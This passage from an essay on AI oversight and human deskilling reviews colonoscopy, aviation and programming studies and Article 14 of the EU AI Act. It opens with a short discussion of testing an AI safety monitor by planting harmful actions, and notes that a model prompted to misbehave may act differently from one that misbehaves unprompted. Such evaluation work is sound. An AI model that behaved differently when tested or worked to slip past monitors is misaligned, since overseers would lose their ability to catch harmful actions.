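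The first measure would make Anthropic's monitoring figures much easier to interpret. If the monitor blocked 990 of 1,000 harmful actions planted by testers, its low blocking rate in normal use would be reassuring, but if it blocked only 200, the same rate would be alarming. Such a test has limits, since an AI told to cause trouble may behave differently from one that does so unprompted.

Chan and colleagues think permission lists, records of researchers' time and surveys about high-stakes decisions are the easiest places to start. These also need careful interpretation. For example, a researcher might spend ten hours a week checking her agents' outputs in both February and August. If the agents produced 100 outputs a week in February and 500 in August, her time for each one fell from six minutes to just over one.

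Reviewing past work takes the most effort but tracks the oversight gap most directly. A simple comparison of defect rates could still mislead. If 5 percent of the changes that people read closely turn out to be defective, compared with 2 percent of those they skimmed, the reason is probably that people chose to read the riskiest changes closely. A company could measure how much close reading helps by choosing at random which changes get it, though it would have to leave out any that are too dangerous to skim.

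## Endoscopists, pilots and programmers who lose skills while still in charge

Chan and colleagues worry that researchers who hand their experiments to AI agents will lose the knowledge they need to find errors. These agents are too new for anyone to have studied their users for years. Doctors, airline pilots and programmers have used simpler machines for longer, and researchers have tested how well they work without those machines. All three groups kept their authority over the work, so any loss of understanding would be easy to miss on a scale that ranks automation by who may decide.

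### A polyp detector in four Polish clinics

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist examines the large bowel with a camera on a flexible tube. She looks for polyps, growths on the lining, and especially for adenomas, the kind that can turn into cancer. Her adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which she finds at least one adenoma. Detection software analyses the camera's video and marks possible polyps on the screen. The endoscopist decides whether each marked spot is a polyp and whether to remove it.

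Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After the introduction, the date of an examination determined whether the software was on, so the researchers could compare unaided examinations from the three months before the introduction with unaided ones from the three months after. They left out the first 100 examinations at each centre after the introduction, to give the doctors time to get used to the software. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged about 28 years of experience.

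| Examinations | Number | Share with at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the software on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age, sex and reason for the examination, and for differences between doctors, the odds of finding an adenoma were 31 percent lower (odds ratio 0.69, interval 0.53 to 0.89). The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

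### The same level before and after

The software is near the bottom of every scale in this table. The placements are inferences from each scale's criteria, and the SAE level is only an analogy.

| Scale | Level of the polyp detector | What would raise the level |
|---|---|---|
| The 1978 list | 2 or 3, since it points out options | It chooses which growths to remove |
| Parasuraman and colleagues' four stages | Some automation of analysis, none of decision or action | It recommends a treatment |
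| SAE driving levels | 0, like a collision warning | It steers the camera for a sustained period |
| Feng and colleagues' user roles | 1, with the doctor as operator | It shares the planning of the examination |
| Zheng and colleagues' permissions | A2, since it only advises | It acts under supervision |
| Epoch AI's levels | AL2, since it assists | It does large parts of the examination |

A decline in the doctor's skill wouldn't move the software up any of these scales. The fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent appeared in examinations with the software switched off, which are at the lowest level of automation because the computer gives no help. A hospital that recorded the level for each examination would have entered the same number before and after the fall.

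The detector also falls below the boundary that the 2014 meta-analysis proposed, which is the point where a machine starts to help choose an action. If the software did cause the decline, that boundary is too high for this kind of work, as Holmberg and colleagues would expect.

### Did the software cause the fall?

Nobody randomly assigned doctors to work with or without exposure to AI, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may have searched less carefully, but the researchers couldn't check this because they had no data on how long each doctor spent withdrawing the camera, which is when most of the searching takes place.

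The later group of patients also included more men, which should have raised the detection rate, but it was slightly younger, which should have lowered it. The adjustment accounts for both, but only roughly for age, because it divides patients into just two groups at 60. The reason for the examination was unknown for more than a third of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, adds that seasonal variation could explain some of the difference. The two centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls, which could partly be a return to normal after an unusually good period.

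The rate with the software on is hard to interpret for similar reasons. It was 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4 percent. The later patients may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been in more of a hurry. The doctors may also have become worse at searching, with the software making up for only half of the loss.

Budzyń and colleagues think it unlikely that the doctors' skills changed gradually for other reasons, because experienced doctors' abilities shouldn't change much in a few months. But this argument also counts against a rapid loss of skill through using AI. They explain the result by assuming that people come to rely on the software and are then less motivated, focused and responsible without it. Rogelberg (2025) reported in Fortune that Romańczyk was surprised by the result and could only speculate that overreliance was part of the cause. If this explanation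 is right, the doctors might still recognise an adenoma as well as ever but put less effort into looking for one. Stronger habits of attention might then restore their performance faster than retraining would.

A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such decline. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without detection software, then with it and finally without it again. The researchers, including Yuichi Mori, who also worked on the earlier study, measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

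| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The software helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it. After it was removed, neither group differed significantly from its starting point. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, one of them only 14, so their result is weak evidence about lasting benefits. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio between the first and last phases was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. A moderate decline is therefore possible, but one as large as the Polish estimate is unlikely, at least for this software and this measure.

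*Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on another colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues, calls the study's results "a reassuring signal". *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians only in the Polish study. Together, these results make it unlikely that detection software quickly makes endoscopists in general worse. They don't rule out a slower decline over years, or a temporary one in clinics where the software is on one day and off the next, as it was in Poland.

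### Pilots who could still steer

Airline pilots have worked with capable automation for decades, so their skills have had much more time to fade. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The pilots flew a simulator with different parts of the automation switched off. Another pilot beside them did routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

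The pilots had mostly kept their hand-flying skills. Only two of the 16 said they ever practised with both the autopilot and the flight director (a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls) off, yet they generally kept to their course and height when flying by hand. But when they had to abandon a landing and climb away, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds while following the flight director by hand, compared with 2 of 32 when flying by hand without it.

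Keeping track of the flight was much harder for the pilots. An airliner's flight management computer follows the route and moves on to each new stage automatically. Without it, the pilots had to navigate by older radio equipment, which none still practised using. Nearly all could operate it, but six of the 16 flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe height for the approach. Only one completed the exercise without a significant navigation error. Casner and colleagues attribute the serious errors to pilots who didn't regularly check the chart, work out where they were and decide what came next.

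The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of faulty instruments and then introduced three faults. Pilots nearly always noticed that something was wrong, but often didn't find out what. When the altimeter lagged, 12 of the 16 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned height, although the cockpit had a working altimeter. When every airspeed reading was wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them between 4 and 13 times. Pilots who had practised puzzling instrument readings in training did no better, possibly because the training covered only a few familiar faults.

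About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the flight. They reported unrelated thoughts 20 percent of the time on autopilot, 12 percent when following the flight director by hand and 7 percent when flying by hand without it. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their skills when they leave everything to the computer, but may keep them if they use the time it frees to follow the flight.

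Mind wandering was only correlated with poor navigation, so some pilots may be less attentive people who would have navigated badly in any aircraft. The study also tested each pilot only once, so it can't show how well the same people navigated 20 years earlier, though all 16 reported considerable early training with the older equipment. A 1971 experiment that Casner and colleagues describe provides some of the missing evidence. Researchers trained pilots to proficiency, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them again. The pilots' hand control held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

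This pattern of loss is worse for a supervisor because the autopilot can usually do the manual flying, but a pilot who doesn't know where the aircraft should be can't tell whether the autopilot is taking it there. The level of automation is the same whether the pilot is following the route on her chart or thinking about something unrelated to the flight.

### Programmers who never learned the skill

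Someone can also supervise work she never learned to do. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, tested this with 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. Half, chosen at random, could ask an AI chat assistant for help, including complete solutions. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks and then took a quiz on Trio without AI.

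The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz, and the group without it averaged 67 percent. The gap was widest on questions about finding and diagnosing errors. Anthropic's own account of the study, *How AI assistance impacts the formation of coding skills* (2026), reports that the AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Four people without AI ran out of time on the second task, while everyone with AI finished it.

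Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of the people with AI and sorted them by how they used the assistant.

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand the code | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |
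| Had it write everything | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Started with questions, then left the coding to it | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |

People in the first and fourth rows both had the assistant write their code, so a scale based on who does the work would put them at the same level. Their average scores were 86 and 39 percent, which shows how much understanding can vary within one level. These groups are tiny, and people who already understood more may have asked better questions, so the table doesn't prove that asking questions caused the higher scores.

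Because participants were randomly assigned, this is better evidence of cause and effect than either the Polish or the pilot study, but the effect is narrower. The quiz came straight after the tasks, and nobody tested whether the gap lasted. The participants also failed to acquire a skill, as Bainbridge feared would happen to operators who had never run a plant by hand, rather than losing one they already had.

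Anthropic expects coding agents to have a larger effect on users' skills than a chat assistant, because they leave the user less to do. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web game similar to noughts and crosses. Some used an agent that edited their code directly, while others used a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. The students with the agent produced more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code.

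These students could accept or reject each edit the agent proposed, and those who accepted edits automatically tended to understand less. Novices with the agent understood their code less well than the experts did, but it was just as accurate, so a manager who looked only at the finished games couldn't have told the two groups apart. All the students later had to add features without the agent. Those who had used it started with better code but did worse than the others once that advantage was accounted for.

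Working programmers described something similar in the survey *Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience Between Developing Software With and Without AI* (2026). They said they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do when they used AI, but reported practically no difference in how often they found and fixed bugs. These are the programmers' impressions, and someone who has lost track of her code may not know how many bugs she misses.

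AI can also help people learn, though this seems to depend partly on whether it does the exercise or responds to their attempt at it. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a trial with about 1,000 secondary school pupils, in which a basic AI tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered scores on a later exam without AI by 17 percent. It also describes a trial with 968 people in which participants practised empathic communication themselves while an AI evaluated and guided them, and improved considerably. *Learning not cheating* (Lira, 2025) found that AI can improve learning by giving people personalised examples of good work.

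### A loop with four steps

The worry about people who remain in charge is that a small loss of skill could feed on itself:

1. The machine does part of the work, so the person gets less practice at it.
2. With less practice, she becomes worse at judging the machine's output.
3. Because she can't judge it well, she accepts more of it.
4. Accepting more leaves her with even less practice.

*Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology*, a survey of lung specialists, likewise treats automation bias and the habit of letting a machine do one's thinking as connected causes of deskilling. The survey asked respondents for their views of the risk but did not measure their skills.

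The programming experiments support the first step for people learning something new, because the group with AI wrote less code and learned less. The 1971 experiment supports the claim that established mental skills fade without practice. The colonoscopy studies conflict, perhaps because endoscopists with detection software still search the bowel themselves and so keep practising.

There is less evidence for the second step. Shen and Tamkin's AI group did worst at finding errors in code, which is similar to judging a machine's output. Five of the 16 pilots also failed to check the faulty altimeter against another one, though nobody knows whether they would have done so earlier in their careers. None of these studies tested whether people with less practice were worse at telling good AI outputs from bad ones.

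The third step is mostly conjecture. Balepur and colleagues found that automatic acceptance was associated with poor understanding, but the acceptance may have caused the poor understanding rather than resulted from it. Experienced Claude Code users switch on auto-approval more often, but they may do so because they know the tool well. And a person who realises her skill has faded might become more cautious and ask a colleague.

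The fourth step is nearly true by definition for a programmer who stops writing or correcting code. It is less certain for an endoscopist, who still has to examine the whole bowel no matter how many of the tool's marks she accepts.

Even if every step in this loop happens, the total loss of practice may be small. Suppose a machine cuts someone's practice by 10 percent, and the resulting loss of judgement leads her to give up another 2 percent. If each further round is also a fifth of the one before, the total loss levels off at 12.5 percent, but if the rounds don't shrink, she eventually stops practising altogether. Nobody has measured these amounts, which would require following the same people for years and recording their practice, their judgement and how much of the machine's output they accept.

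### Skills that nobody misses

People have long dropped skills that tools made unnecessary. Shen and Tamkin mention accounting software, which freed people from doing calculations so they could look for better bookkeeping and tax strategies. Few people think an accountant is less in charge because she can't quickly add a long column of figures in her head. On this view, a programmer who forgets the exact wording of a command has lost nothing important, and Shen and Tamkin expect this kind of knowledge to matter less in the future.

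This reply works when the tool is reliable and someone else can check it. The accountant's software adds correctly almost every time, and anyone who doubts a total can repeat the sum with a different program. She also still understands what the total means, so even if she could no longer do any mental arithmetic, she could notice that a small shop's electricity bill can't be two million pounds.

Losing a skill to a tool is a problem when the person who loses it still has to check the tool. The 747 pilots rarely needed to navigate by hand, but they needed to know where they were whenever the computer or an instrument was wrong. Making the machine very reliable doesn't solve this on its own, because it then fails too rarely to keep anyone in practice. A second person helps only if her judgement is independent. Two programmers who both learned the library from the same assistant might miss the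 same mistake.

Polyp detection is a harder case because patients could benefit even as doctors' unaided skill declined, if the software were always on and found more adenomas than doctors ever had alone. Budzyń and colleagues cite 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the detection rate by about 8 percentage points on average. But they point out that the doctors in such trials may have already become worse at working unaided, which would exaggerate the software's benefit. In their own figures, the software seems to add 2.9 points to the later unaided rate of 22.4 percent, but the result is still 3.1 points below the rate before the software arrived. Doctors who had never used the software would provide a fairer comparison, but they will become harder to find as it spreads.

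An endoscopist who misses a polyp also may not find out for years, if ever, whereas an accountant who makes a mistake hears from the tax office and a programmer sees the program crash. The endoscopist therefore has little chance to notice that she still needed a skill she thought unnecessary.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require some protection of understanding as well as authority. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, meaning AI whose uses the Act considers especially risky for health, safety or basic rights. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text. Providers, the companies that supply such a system, must deliver it in a way that enables overseers to do the following, "as appropriate and proportionate":

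- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected results;
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system gives information or recommendations for a person's decision;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or override its output;
- intervene or stop it.

The first three concern understanding, and the last two concern authority and the practical ability to act. A separate article requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

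These duties would have applied from August 2026, but the EU postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 and, for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, 2 August 2028. Those products include medical devices, so the later date would apply to a polyp detector that counts as high-risk. Ordinary coding assistants aren't high-risk in themselves, and aircraft have separate safety rules, so Article 14 is likely to affect mainly the endoscopists.

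The article requires providers to enable people to understand the system, but it doesn't say how anyone should find out whether they do. An endoscopist could read a company's clear manual, list of known weaknesses and warning about overreliance, and her unaided detection rate could still fall. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the duty to make people aware of the bias will be hard to enforce. It also objects that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address how design and working conditions cause the bias. Awareness may not help much, since a doctor can know about automation bias and still search less carefully at the end of a long day.

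*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) treats understanding the system and staying aware of overreliance as parts of effective oversight, and looks at how to test for compliance. Routine statistics wouldn't be enough to test a single doctor. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 28.4 to 22.4 percent, a hospital would need about 820 of her unaided examinations from before the fall and 820 from after it. The Polish doctors averaged about 42 each in the three months before the software arrived, so collecting each set would take nearly five years. A hospital could get an answer much sooner by testing her on recorded examinations that contain known polyps, with the software's marks removed, but Article 14 doesn't require hospitals to do this.
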